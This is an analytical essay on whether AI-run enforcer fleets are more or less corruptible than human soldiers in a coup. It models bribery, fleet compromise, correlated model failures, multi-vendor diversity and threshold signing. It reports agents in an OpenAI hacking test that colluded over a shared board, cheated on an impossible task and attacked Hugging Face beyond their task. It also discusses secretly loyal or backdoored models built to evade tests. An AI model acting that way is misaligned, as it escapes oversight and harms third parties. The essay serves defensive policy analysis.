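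The evidence for disabling many machines is much stronger than the evidence for steering them. Attackers have steered large numbers of machines when the orders were simple. In 2016 criminals used a network called Mirai, made up of about 600,000 hijacked cameras, routers and similar devices, to flood websites with traffic. Patrol robots would be harder to steer because they have to reach the right street and tell the plotter's people from the government's, while a camera can send traffic from anywhere.

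### Whether copies act alike

Even without detailed orders, machines that run the same model might respond to a situation in the same way. The best evidence comes from an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, when AI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident gives a rough idea of how far one course of action can spread among copies. It doesn't show how easily an attacker could take over a model, because the agents misbehaved without anyone having done so.

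OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on a shared board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI accepted METR's count, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

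The share of agents that took part depends on which ones are counted. About 58 percent of the agents that used the board joined the attack. The share was over 90 percent among the 533 that METR counted as active on the board at that stage, all of which had been there for at least four hours before the attack began. OpenAI launched "tens of thousands" of agents in all, and even if that means only 20,000, less than 4 percent of them took part. These figures are approximate because METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools that it said were often unreliable.

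The higher shares partly reflect what those agents had in common. Many had a task that was accidentally impossible, and they were looking for a way to cheat. They also persuaded each other. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, which others passed on, and METR traced assignments back to it in nine of 30 randomly chosen cases. The agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but they wanted to help their "peers". This looks more like the soldiers who walked away from an outpost near Idlib because the others were leaving than like 700 copies independently making the same choice.

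They were also copies of several models, although OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the attack primarily to one internal research prototype. Copies of that prototype may have agreed with each other even more often than the combined figures suggest.

The incident suggests that robots sharing a model won't necessarily behave the same way, but that those in the same situation and in contact with each other can act together remarkably closely. A poisoned model might therefore turn nearly all the robots around the palace but few of those directing traffic elsewhere. If the robots can message one another, a change the attacker planted in only some of them might also spread to others. The attacker still might not control the result, because the OpenAI agents sometimes duplicated each other's work and occasionally stopped cooperating and came into conflict.

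### Access that works once

Using a compromise usually reveals it. A spy in a ministry can pass on documents for years, but 8,000 patrol robots standing idle will attract attention within minutes. The owner can then disconnect them, replace the key and repair the flaw. Maschmeyer notes that secret military operations can continue after they are exposed, while discovery typically ends an operation that depends on infiltration. Within days of the SolarWinds backdoor's discovery, security companies took over the web address it contacted and used it to switch the backdoor off, though the hackers may have kept other ways into networks they had already explored.

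One use may be enough for a coup, provided the robots stay turned until the coup is decided. The Ukrainian power companies recovered within hours because their staff could still operate the equipment by hand. After the CrowdStrike accident, technicians had to repair many computers one at a time, and it took six days to get 97 percent of them running again. Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems. An attacker who damages the robots' software so badly that they can't accept a repair gains more time than one who orders them to stop, but he can't then use those robots himself.

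An attack that can be used only once is also hard to rehearse. The attacker can practise on a robot of his own, but a trial on the real fleet might give him away, so he may not find out whether his software works across thousands of robots until the day of the attack. However, defenders don't always act when they detect an intruder. All the power companies that lost control in 2015 had detected the intruders months earlier, and none of them acted.

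Access can also disappear before the attacker uses it. A stolen key works until the manufacturer replaces it, a backdoor in a model may vanish when the manufacturer trains a new model, and a routine update can remove a flaw the manufacturer didn't know about. If each monthly update has a 5 percent chance of closing the attacker's way in, he has a 54 percent chance of still having it after a year. If he needs two separate ways in, one to the robots and one to the network that carries his orders, the chance that both survive falls to 29 percent.

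Some flaws last much longer. In the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart examined more than 200 flaws that their finders had kept secret. They estimated that the flaws lasted 6.9 years on average, though a quarter lasted no more than about a year and a half. Flaws probably don't last as long now in software whose makers use AI to find them, as Mozilla did with Firefox, but they may last just as long in robots that rarely receive updates.

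A plotter who holds such access therefore has a reason to act early, even if the political timing is poor. The army may also transfer a bribed commander before the chosen night, but the plotter then loses only one garrison.

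## Cost per enforcer and the size of the worst event

Bribery costs *b*/(*g* × *d*) for each soldier turned, and a compromise costs *F*/(*s* × *r* × *N*) for each machine, where *N* is the size of the fleet. Doubling the fleet therefore halves the attacker's cost per machine, while a plotter's cost per soldier does not fall when the army doubles.

The commander in the earlier example wanted $500,000, had 100 soldiers who would follow him and delivered half the time, so each soldier cost $10,000. Suppose one attempt on a fleet costs $10 million, works 10 percent of the time and turns 60 percent of the machines when it does. In a fleet of 10,000, the attempt turns 600 machines on average, at about $16,700 each. In a fleet of 100,000 it turns 6,000, at about $1,670 each. The two routes cost the same per enforcer when

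*N* = (*F* × *g* × *d*) / (*s* × *r* × *b*)

With these values, that is a fleet of about 16,700 machines.

All these inputs are illustrative. The commander is invented, the attack's cost and chance of success come from rough ranges, and the reach of 60 percent lies between the invented values for machines that must obey (31 percent) and machines that only have to stop (80 percent). Changing one input at a time changes the break-even size greatly.

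| Input | Value above | Lower value and its break-even | Higher value and its break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one attempt (*F*) | $10 million | $1 million: 1,700 machines | $100 million: 167,000 |
| Success chance (*s*) | 10% | 3%: 55,600 | 30%: 5,600 |
| Reach (*r*) | 60% | 31%: 32,300 | 80%: 12,500 |
| Cost per bribed soldier | $10,000 | $400: 417,000 | $100,000: 1,700 |

The price of a soldier affects the comparison as much as anything about the machines. The $400 figure is roughly what the CIA's Afghan offers cost per soldier if half the commanders deliver, and at that price hardly any fleet would be large enough to make hacking cheaper than bribery. The $100,000 figure is the cost per soldier if the $500,000 commander has only ten followers, also assuming that half of such commanders deliver.

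*F* and *s* also tend to rise together. By the earlier estimates, a small team might spend $1 million for a 3 percent chance of success, a state-backed team $10 million for 12 percent, and a top state $100 million for 30 percent. In a fleet of 10,000, the costs per machine are about $5,600, $13,900 and $55,600. The small team pays the least per machine because the budget grows faster than the chance of success. But a failed attempt may lead the manufacturer to replace its keys, so a plotter who expects only one try has good reason to pay more for better odds.

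### The price of reaching the threshold

The average cost per enforcer is calculated over every enforcer turned, including those the plotter doesn't need. If he needs 3,000 out of 10,000, a successful compromise gives him another 3,000 machines that are of little use to him. At $10 million an attempt and a one-in-ten chance of success, he can expect to spend $100 million before an attempt succeeds. Bribing sixty commanders costs $30 million and turns 3,000 soldiers on average. If he always needs 30 percent of the force, bribery costs $100 million only when the force reaches about 33,000, twice the earlier break-even size.

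The risk of exposure changes this result. If each person he approaches has a 1 percent chance of reporting him, his best plan against an army of 10,000 is to bribe about 70 commanders for $35 million. This gives him about a 45 percent chance of keeping the secret and turning at least 3,000 soldiers, or $78 million per success, assuming he has paid everyone before the plot comes out. Against an army of 20,000, he needs about 135 commanders and succeeds less than a quarter of the time, at about $290 million per success. The compromise still costs $100 million, so the two routes now cost the same for an army of between 11,000 and 12,000. At a 5 percent chance of being reported, bribery costs over $1 billion per success even against the smaller army.

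"Cost per success" assumes that a plotter who fails can try again. A foreign hacker usually can, but a colonel in prison can't.

### Who gains from the change

Bribery suits people with local contacts and modest funds. A colonel with twenty years' service knows which commanders are in debt and which hate the minister. If he needs only one garrison, he can buy it for $500,000. He probably couldn't write software for a patrol robot or pay someone else to write it.

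Compromising a shared model suits people with technical skill and capital, who don't need to know any officers. They may also work from abroad, where the police can't arrest them. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* lists these possible attackers: a foreign power with advanced hacking, an employee of an AI company, a misaligned AI system (one whose goals differ from those its developers intended), and combinations of these. A combination could be especially effective, since a foreign service that recruits an employee gets the employee's access as well as its own tools.

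Some employees would be more useful than others to someone trying to compromise a model. On AXRP, Davidson singles out those who run the last stages of training, because they shape the model's goals. They would be more useful still if they colluded with the team that tests the model, or if they could read the tests and train the model to pass them. For this reason, he wants companies to keep these teams separate.

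The reward for compromising a model also grows as states rely more on AI. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, leading models already serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and support targeting, and each new responsibility makes covert influence over them more valuable. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that a state which subverted a widely used American model could gain substantial leverage with the United States largely unaware. A larger fleet is therefore both cheaper to attack per machine and a more attractive target, so its owner should expect more attempts.

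Heads of state and company executives may need to spend far less than $10 million, because they already have authority over the machines or the people who build them. Davidson says in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* that he expects the danger of a coup to come from strong incentives, fast progress and the ordinary wish for more influence, without any single flagrantly malicious decision. He doesn't claim that any of these leaders is planning a coup.

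### The average and the spread

Let *p* be the chance that any given enforcer turns in a given year. A force of *N* then loses *N* × *p* enforcers a year on average, whether they turn separately or together. The spread around that average depends on the correlation *ρ*. If enforcers turn independently, each adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance of the total. If they tend to turn together, each pairing of one enforcer with another adds a further *ρ* × *p*(1 − *p*). There are *N*(*N* − 1) such pairings if each pair counts once in each direction, so

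variance = *N* *p* (1 − *p*) [1 + (*N* − 1) *ρ*]

The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year lies from the average, is the square root of the variance. The table compares three forces of 10,000 with a *p* of 1 percent. It assumes full reach, so a successful compromise turns every machine.

| How enforcers turn | Average per year | Standard deviation | Chance that 3,000 turn in a year |
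|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers turn independently (*ρ* = 0) | 100 | 10 | Practically none |
| Garrisons of 100 turn together (average *ρ* ≈ 0.01) | 100 | 100 | Practically none |
| The whole fleet turns as one (*ρ* = 1) | 100 | 995 | 1% |

For the garrisons, *ρ* is an average over all pairs of soldiers. Each soldier turns whenever the 99 others in his garrison do, and independently of everyone else, so his average correlation with the other 9,999 soldiers is about 0.01. Even this small correlation multiplies the variance by 100. The fleet loses an average of 100 machines a year, but it loses none in 99 years out of 100 and all 10,000 in the other.

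Two armies can have the same standard deviation but very different worst years. Suppose soldiers turn independently, except that about once in 900 years a cascade takes 3,000 of them. If ordinary betrayals are slightly rarer, so that the average is still 100 a year, the standard deviation is about 100, the same as for the garrisons. Yet this army can lose 3,000 soldiers in one year, which is practically impossible for the army of garrisons. A government should therefore look directly at the chance of losing the threshold number.

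Suppose the machines are ten times harder to turn, with a *p* of 0.1 percent. The fleet loses 10 machines a year on average, compared with 100 soldiers. But there is still a 0.1 percent chance each year that the whole fleet turns, or about 3 percent over 30 years, a risk the army of independent garrisons doesn't have.

Real soldiers don't turn independently, as the collapse of Assad's army showed. If the human force also has a 0.5 percent chance each year of a cascade in which everyone turns, it loses about 150 soldiers a year on average. Its yearly chance of losing all 3,000 is five times that of the machines, and its chance over 30 years is 14 percent. Since 1950, countries have had successful coups at about four times that yearly rate, so 0.5 percent isn't unreasonably high for the world as a whole, though it is probably much too high for an old democracy.

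The 0.1 percent figure for the machines also needs justification. With full reach, *p* is the number of attempts per year multiplied by the success chance *s*. If *s* is 10 percent, a *p* of 0.1 percent means one attack on the fleet per century. At the same *s*, one attack every 20 years would make the fleet as risky as the army with cascades. If someone attacks every year, which seems plausible for a major power's robots, *s* has to be below 0.5 percent for the machines to be safer than that army.

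### When corruptibility falls, rises or concentrates

Replacing soldiers with machines makes a force less corruptible overall if it lowers both the average number turned and the chance of losing the threshold number, and more corruptible if it raises both. If the average falls but that chance rises, corruptibility becomes more concentrated. The table compares three fleets with the army that loses 150 soldiers a year on average and has a 0.5 percent chance of a cascade.

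| Fleet's yearly chance of compromise | Average turned per year | Chance that 3,000 turn | Compared with the army |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.1% | Falls |
| 1% | 100 | 1% | Concentrates |
| 3% | 300 | 3% | Rises |

The boundaries are at 0.5 and 1.5 percent, but they depend on which army the machines replace. Compared with garrisons where defection never spreads from one to another, even the safest of these fleets concentrates corruptibility. A country with frequent coups might therefore gain from a fleet that would endanger a stable democracy.

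### Machines trained to refuse

The argument that machine enforcers would be less corruptible than people depends on the machines refusing illegal orders. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that governments use AI agents for policing, surveillance and other coercive work only if developers have trained them to obey core constitutional and criminal law, even when a superior orders them to break it. They want the US Congress to make this a condition of funding, with a set test that each agency's systems must pass before use.

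A briber would have little leverage over such a machine. It would have no salary to lose, no debts and no family to protect. It would also have no personal stake in being on the winning side, so a radio announcement that the generals had joined the coup would give it no reason to join too. The coordination problem that brings down armies would disappear, unless the machines influenced one another as OpenAI's agents did in July.

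Correlation can also work in the state's favour. Forethought's *AI character is a big deal* describes how Soviet coup plotters in 1991 ordered the Alpha Group, a special forces unit, to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin and the democratic opposition were sheltering. The commanders refused, and the coup collapsed. If a plotter could ask 100 such units, each with an independent 95 percent chance of refusing, he would almost certainly find at least one that obeyed. If all 100 ran the same model and responded to the order in the same way, there would be a 95 percent chance that they all refused.

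A shared component may also be cheaper to protect. A ruler who raises officers' pay to make bribes more expensive has to raise it in every garrison, whereas spending $50 million to guard one signing key costs $500 per machine in a fleet of 100,000.

Davidson comes closest to claiming that machines could do better than soldiers. He told AXRP that a constitutional crisis today ends in a power struggle, and he hopes AI systems acting on sensible principles would improve on that. He has also suggested governments could program them to maintain democratic checks and balances, which might make societies harder to seize than they are now. Forethought believes countermeasures could bring the risk of AI-enabled coups down to very low levels if work on them starts immediately.

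Some developers already train models to refuse this kind of request. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its models to have. In a passage quoted in the California Law Review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, it says Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

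Researchers disagree about whether training can make refusal reliable. Older AI systems ran on rules that programmers wrote, so someone would have had to translate the law into code. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think current models can handle the vague language of real laws, but a model that understands the law might still break it. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) objects that nobody can reduce a trained model's behaviour to fixed rules, so it is misleading to compare such a model with software that makes a crime technically impossible.

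A rule can also leave gaps. In one of Forethought's examples, a general tells an AI system to build a regiment that is loyal only to him and able to break the law. The system obeys the law itself, but no rule forbids it from creating other systems that don't, so it complies.

In a coup, the law may be unclear. The president, the legislature and the courts may each claim to be acting legally, and the machines need some way to choose between them. Davidson suggests that they could predict how Supreme Court judges acting reasonably and in good faith would rule. But he accepts that machines which follow today's law too strictly could block changes that people would later be glad of, such as the American colonies' illegal break from Britain.

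Governments may not want machines that refuse. *"I'm afraid I can't do that"*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, notes that Amnesty International objects to autonomous weapons partly because they can't refuse an illegal order, yet governments defend these weapons by promising that humans will stay in control. In a Forethought hypothetical, a model sabotages a military operation it reasonably considers unjust, and the president replaces it with a competitor's model that simply follows instructions.

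Forethought acknowledges that competition may push companies towards obedient models, and that users can retrain a model or divide a forbidden task into innocent-looking parts. But it argues that constitutional crises are rare, so customers have little commercial reason to care how a model behaves in one, and a company could train it to refuse at almost no cost. This argument is more convincing for a general-purpose assistant than for an army's robots, because the customer for the robots may be the head of state.

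Even perfect obedience to the law protects only against illegal orders. An attacker with the signing key can install software that was never trained to follow the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan also raise the possibility of a backdoor that switches off the legal constraints. Law-following training would remove most bribery and perhaps most cascades, but would leave *F* and *s* almost unchanged for an outside attacker.

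The field is also young. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) records discussions among more than forty scholars, not a consensus. They considered the limits of suing over harm done by a government's AI agents and the danger that machines might enforce every law perfectly.

### Soldiers who would have said no

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan also make much of the case that corruptibility rises. They use the term "AI henchmen" for agents trained to be loyal to whoever gives them orders, with no built-in respect for the law. Their main example comes from Supreme Court Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who imagined a president ordering the special forces unit Seal Team Six to assassinate a political rival. Human soldiers have a legal duty to refuse such an order and can go to prison if they don't. A court can't meaningfully punish a machine, so the threat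 of prison wouldn't deter an AI henchman.

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) call their longer treatment of the proposal only a first step. They also warn that government AI agents not trained to follow the law may obey unlawful orders much more readily than human employees do.

Davidson thinks American soldiers would be very unlikely to help a president seize power, but he isn't confident that current law would forbid a president from buying robots that obey only him. The president could argue that he is the commander-in-chief and that drones have never checked whether an order was legal. If that argument succeeded, he could turn the whole force without bribing anyone or stealing a key. The robots would still count as turned, because they would be serving him against the state.

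Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent, a number he called "very made up", and gave no period. Spread evenly over 20 years, that would be about 0.5 percent a year, the same as the invented cascade rate. US soldiers have never carried out a successful coup. Davidson's estimate also includes some routes that involve no compromised fleet.

This case is strongest for stable democracies, where soldiers' reluctance is an effective safeguard that automation would remove. It is weaker where soldiers already obey a dictator or overthrow the government every few years. It also depends on how governments design the robots, which they have yet to decide. They could design them to carry out an order only after several officials approve it, or to reject illegal orders.

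### A single point of failure

The argument that corruptibility becomes concentrated depends on weapons sharing a supplier. Davidson points out that arms companies can't easily stage coups today, because they would have to collude with one another and find soldiers to use the weapons. Autonomous weapons remove the need for soldiers. If one AI project's systems also designed all of an army's weapons, he says, that project would be a single point of failure. Forethought similarly warns that a few shared flaws might leave most of an army open to compromise.

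An army can plan for steady losses. If one drone in ten fails on an average day, commanders can send ten percent more and keep others in reserve. A reserve doesn't help if its drones depend on the same key as the deployed ones and fail at the same moment.

Davidson also gives the best objection. He expects a real army to have hundreds of different AI systems controlling hundreds of kinds of equipment, rather than one general-purpose model running every weapon directly. Contractors and military security staff would review the designs. Keeping secret control of all the systems might be impossible. He considers this a serious reason for hope, though he doesn't know how hard keeping that control would be.

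Many moderate assumptions lead to this outcome. Machines don't take small bribes, so the average loss tends to fall, but an army that has never had a mass defection could now lose all its enforcers at once. Corruptibility falls only if the machines are very hard to compromise or the soldiers they replace are fairly prone to coups. This comparison doesn't cover how much an army can lower the risk by using several models.

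### Ten quiet years

Small betrayals can warn a government about larger ones. If each person a plotter approaches has a 5 percent chance of reporting him, 60 approaches produce three reports on average. Even if nobody reports the plot, the government may notice officers spending their bribes, or units starting to desert because they expect to lose. It can then replace commanders or pay its soldiers before enough of them turn.

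A fleet that turns all at once may give no such signal. Suppose its owner thinks it equally likely that the yearly chance of compromise is 1 percent or 0.1 percent. Ten years without a compromise would happen 90 percent of the time with the more dangerous fleet and 99 percent of the time with the safer one. After ten such years, he should think it 52 percent likely that he has the safer fleet, up from 50 percent. With 10,000 soldiers who turn independently, he could tell the two values apart within a year by checking whether about 100 or about 10 had turned.

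He would need about 3,000 years without an incident to be 95 percent confident that the yearly chance of one is at most 0.1 percent. He could combine the records of many similar fleets, but other states may hide their incidents, and software changes too quickly for old records to be a good guide.

Attacks on machines can give a different kind of warning. If only one attempt in ten works, the owner may notice the other nine. A technician may also report a bribe, as the Tesla employee did. But such warnings help only if someone acts on them. Assad's officers took money to let soldiers leave, so the betrayals were common knowledge in the army, but the government still lost the army.

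*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a deployed model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. People could discover this because the model answered questions from the public. A secret loyalty would be harder to notice in a robot if it mattered only on the day of a coup, because the robot might behave perfectly until then.

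The owner can test models in staged scenarios. Forethought recommends that several independent groups do this across a wide range of scenarios to find cases where the models would help with a coup. These tests should expose a model that readily obeys illegal orders. They are less likely to expose one that misbehaves only after a secret trigger, or one whose makers trained it to recognise tests.

Machines that report crimes could replace some of the lost warnings. In a second version of Forethought's story about the general, the AI system recognises his plan, refuses and reports him. If every system did this, a plotter who had to give his orders to one would face an exposure risk *q* close to 100 percent, far higher than with human officers. But an attacker who can replace the model can also remove the reporting.

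As another safeguard, Davidson suggests that AI companies send copies of their models to a secure store that the companies can't alter. Investigators could test the copies years later with better methods, so anyone who planted a loyalty could still be caught then. The store would need to check that each copy matches the model actually in use. This could deter an executive who expects to remain subject to the law, but is unlikely to deter one who expects to control the courts by then.

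For now, people inside AI companies provide some of the missing warning. Davidson thinks that if a company told all its staff about a planned coup, the news would soon leak. But Forethought expects AI to replace many of the people who build these systems. A plot that now needs 50 engineers might then need only two, so far fewer people could report it.

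## What changes when the single point is split

A government that fears losing every machine at once can use several models instead of one. Suppose it replaces the model that runs all 10,000 of its machines with five models that run 2,000 each. The five models come from different suppliers and have separate keys and update channels. Each has a 1 percent chance of being compromised per year, independently of the others, and a compromise turns every machine that runs the model.

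The chance that at least one model is compromised in a given year is 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9 percent, so the government loses machines about five times as often as before. But compromising one model gives the attacker only 2,000 of the 3,000 machines he needs. The chance that two or more models are compromised in the same year is about 0.1 percent, a tenth of the risk with a single model. The average loss stays at 100 machines a year, but the standard deviation drops from 995 to about 445.

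The government is also more likely to get a warning. A year in which only one model is compromised is about 49 times as likely as a year in which more than one is, so the government will probably lose 2,000 machines, and find out why, before it loses 4,000.

### Why two models can be worse than one

The benefit of splitting depends on how many models the attacker needs. The last column of the table assumes that a tenth of each model's risk comes from a cause shared by all the models.

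| Models | Machines per model | Models needed for 3,000 machines | Chance that some turn | Chance that 3,000 turn, independent models | Chance that 3,000 turn, a tenth of the risk in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 5,000 | 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| 4 | 2,500 | 2 | 3.9% | 0.06% | 0.15% |
| 5 | 2,000 | 2 | 4.9% | 0.10% | 0.18% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 3 | 9.6% | 0.01% | 0.11% |
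| 20 | 500 | 6 | 18% | Practically none | 0.10% |

With two models, compromising either one gives the attacker enough machines, so his chance of success doubles. Four models are slightly safer than five, because he must compromise two in both cases and has fewer pairs to choose from with four.

If 1,000 machines were enough, the plotter would need to compromise only one of the five models, and his chance of success would be 4.9 percent. Davidson gives such an example, an army in which a loyal tenth wins because the rest do nothing. Variety therefore protects a government only if each model runs fewer machines than a plotter needs, and the number he needs depends on whether the other machines would resist.

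These figures also assume that each of the five models is as well protected as the single one was. If the government divides the same security budget among them, each may be easier to compromise. Once each model's yearly chance of being compromised exceeds about 3.3 percent, the government is more likely to lose 3,000 machines than it was with one model.

### A cause common to every model

Suppose that 0.1 percentage points of each model's 1 percent risk come from an event that would compromise all five. The chance of losing 3,000 machines then rises from 0.10 to about 0.18 percent. That event accounts for 0.10 points of the new total, and the other 0.08 come from two or more models being compromised separately in the same year.

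Adding models reduces only the second part, the risk from separate compromises. With ten models the attacker must compromise three, and the chance of three separate compromises in one year is less than 0.01 percent. The chance of a common cause is still 0.1 percent, because it compromises ten models as easily as five. It now accounts for more than nine tenths of the total risk. Going from ten models to twenty would lower the total from 0.11 to 0.10 percent, while halving the common risk instead would lower it to 0.06 percent.

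Five suppliers may all use the same AI tools to write their software, and the buyer may not realise it. Banerjee and Aarne imagine an attack through such a tool in 2028, when AI writes about 95 percent of new code at the leading US technology companies. Chinese intelligence poisons a popular coding agent so that it adds subtle bugs when it recognises American software, and nobody discovers this for nine months. If five robot makers had used that agent, they would have sold five different programs with flaws that the same attacker knew how to find.

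*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI models to write, defend and attack software, argues that a mixture of models from different vendors remains exposed to poison in the training data they share. Vendors train on overlapping public data, sometimes start from the same base model, and test against the same benchmarks.

### Twenty-seven programs for one missile interceptor

Engineers tried to make systems safer through variety long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs for the same job, and the system compares the results. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its flaps and slats. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red if two programs disagreed. The method works best if the programs fail independently.

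Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in a 1984 experiment, which they published in a 1986 journal article, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their output with that of a program they trusted.

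Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right in more than 99 percent of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which can fail when the computer rounds the numbers. Using two universities did not prevent shared faults, and a preliminary analysis found that every one involved programs from both.

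The programs had at most 1,004 lines and addressed a single problem, so the tenfold excess may not apply elsewhere. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it fails. Some of its supporters attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics' statements about their work were inaccurate.

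About forty years later, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues ran a similar test on AI-written programs (*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, 2026). Twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 88 to 91 percent, less than half the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model had written all the programs, the vote achieved less than 30 percent of that possible gain. Using different models therefore helped, but much less than a designer assuming independence would have expected.

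### Errors that language models share

The largest comparison of language models, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), also found that models share wrong answers more often than chance would predict. It examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, and of 349 models to about 12,000. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time in the first set, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the second set, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random.

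Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. An army that buys the best model from each of five suppliers may therefore get less variety than one that accepts some weaker models. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

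Even models that err independently will share more wrong answers than random guessing would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* and still found that models shared more errors than chance would explain. They also looked for a better guide to variety than the supplier's name by compressing pairs of answers from 38 models, since texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. Pairs of models that differed most by this measure had about half as many excess shared errors as the pairs that differed least. An army could use such a measure to choose its models, though the relationship is fairly weak and the tests covered ordinary questions, not armed robots.

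Shared errors about the law would matter most for machines that are supposed to refuse illegal orders. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. If five police models make the same error about an emergency law, a plotter who finds it can give all five an illegal order that they would classify as legal.

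### From errors to attacks

How far these results apply to attacks depends on the kind of attack. Accidental errors occur when a difficult case comes up by chance, whereas an attacker searches for cases that several models get wrong. The measured overlap may therefore understate the danger from an attacker who tries to mislead the models, for example with a false legal argument or a pattern painted on a truck.

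It is less clear whether one poisoning attack would compromise several models. Models that learn from the same web pages may pick up the same backdoor, but their developers filter the data and train the models differently. The studies provide almost no evidence about stolen keys. How similar two models' mistakes are doesn't determine whether their keys are stored separately or whether they depend on the same signing server.

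The 60 percent figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it also does not estimate the correlation *ρ* between compromises. The common share of one tenth in the five-model example is an assumption too. If compromises of two or more models were ten times as frequent as independence implies, as joint failures were in Knight and Leveson's experiment, the government would lose 3,000 machines about 1 percent of the time, which is no better than with a single model.

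A government also can't settle by testing whether the models fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper, argue that experiments can't establish independence when failures have to be extremely rare, and the five-model example relies on large losses happening about once in 1,000 years. The government can still look for shared parts by requiring each supplier to list its data sources, coding tools, chips and subcontractors, and then replace whatever appears on several lists.

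### Three signatures out of five

Even a force with only one model can use threshold signing to divide the power to change it. In a 3-of-5 scheme, five people each hold a share of the signing key, and any three together can sign.

A common way to make the shares uses a parabola. Three points determine a parabola, but infinitely many parabolas pass through any two. Suppose the curve is *y* = *x*² + 2*x* + 7 and the key is its height at *x* = 0, which is 7. The five holders receive its heights at *x* = 1 to 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. The first three holders can combine their shares to get the key, since 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7. Real schemes use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which two shares reveal nothing about the key.

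With threshold signing, the holders never need to put the key together:

1. The manufacturer sends all five holders the update and its source code.
2. Each holder builds the software from the source code on a separate computer and checks that the result matches the update.
3. Each holder who approves uses their share to compute a partial signature. The share itself never leaves its device.
4. A server combines three partial signatures into one ordinary signature.
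5. The robots check that signature and install the update. With only two partial signatures, the server can't produce one that they accept.

A plotter now has to bribe three people instead of one. He can approach exactly three, all of whom must cooperate, or approach all five and hope that three do. The table uses the earlier invented price of $1.7 million per technician and a 5 percent chance that any given person reports him.

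| | One signer | 3 of 5, approaching three | 3 of 5, approaching five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes | $1.7 million | $5.1 million | $8.5 million |
| Chance of secrecy | 95% | 86% | 77% |
| Chance of secrecy and enough signatures, if half of those bribed deliver | 48% | 11% | 39% |
| The same, if a fifth deliver | 19% | 0.7% | 4.5% |

Splitting the key among five holders does little to stop a plotter who can afford to bribe them all if half of them do what he paid for. If only a fifth do, his chance of success falls from 19 percent to under 5 percent. Threshold signing therefore works best when most of the holders are already hard to corrupt. Holders who work for separate institutions may also be more willing to report him. If each approach has a 20 percent chance of being reported, all five stay secret only a third of the time.

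The scheme also makes theft harder. If a thief has an independent 10 percent chance of stealing each share, his chance of getting at least three of the five falls to about 0.9 percent. But suppose all five holders keep their shares in the same type of device, and there is a 2 percent chance that he knows a flaw that lets him steal every share. His overall chance is then at least 2 percent, however many shares the scheme requires.

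Software that all the signers use can be another weak point. In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, which required several people to sign large transfers. They had tampered with the web page where the signers reviewed transfers, so the signers approved one that looked routine. Holders who build the software themselves are safer than those who rely on what a screen shows, but all five can still miss a bug hidden in the source code.

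A common superior can defeat the scheme without any technical skill. If all five holders work for the manufacturer, its chief executive can order three of them to sign, or replace those who refuse. It would be safer to divide the shares among, say, the manufacturer, the defence ministry, the legislature, a court and an outside auditor.

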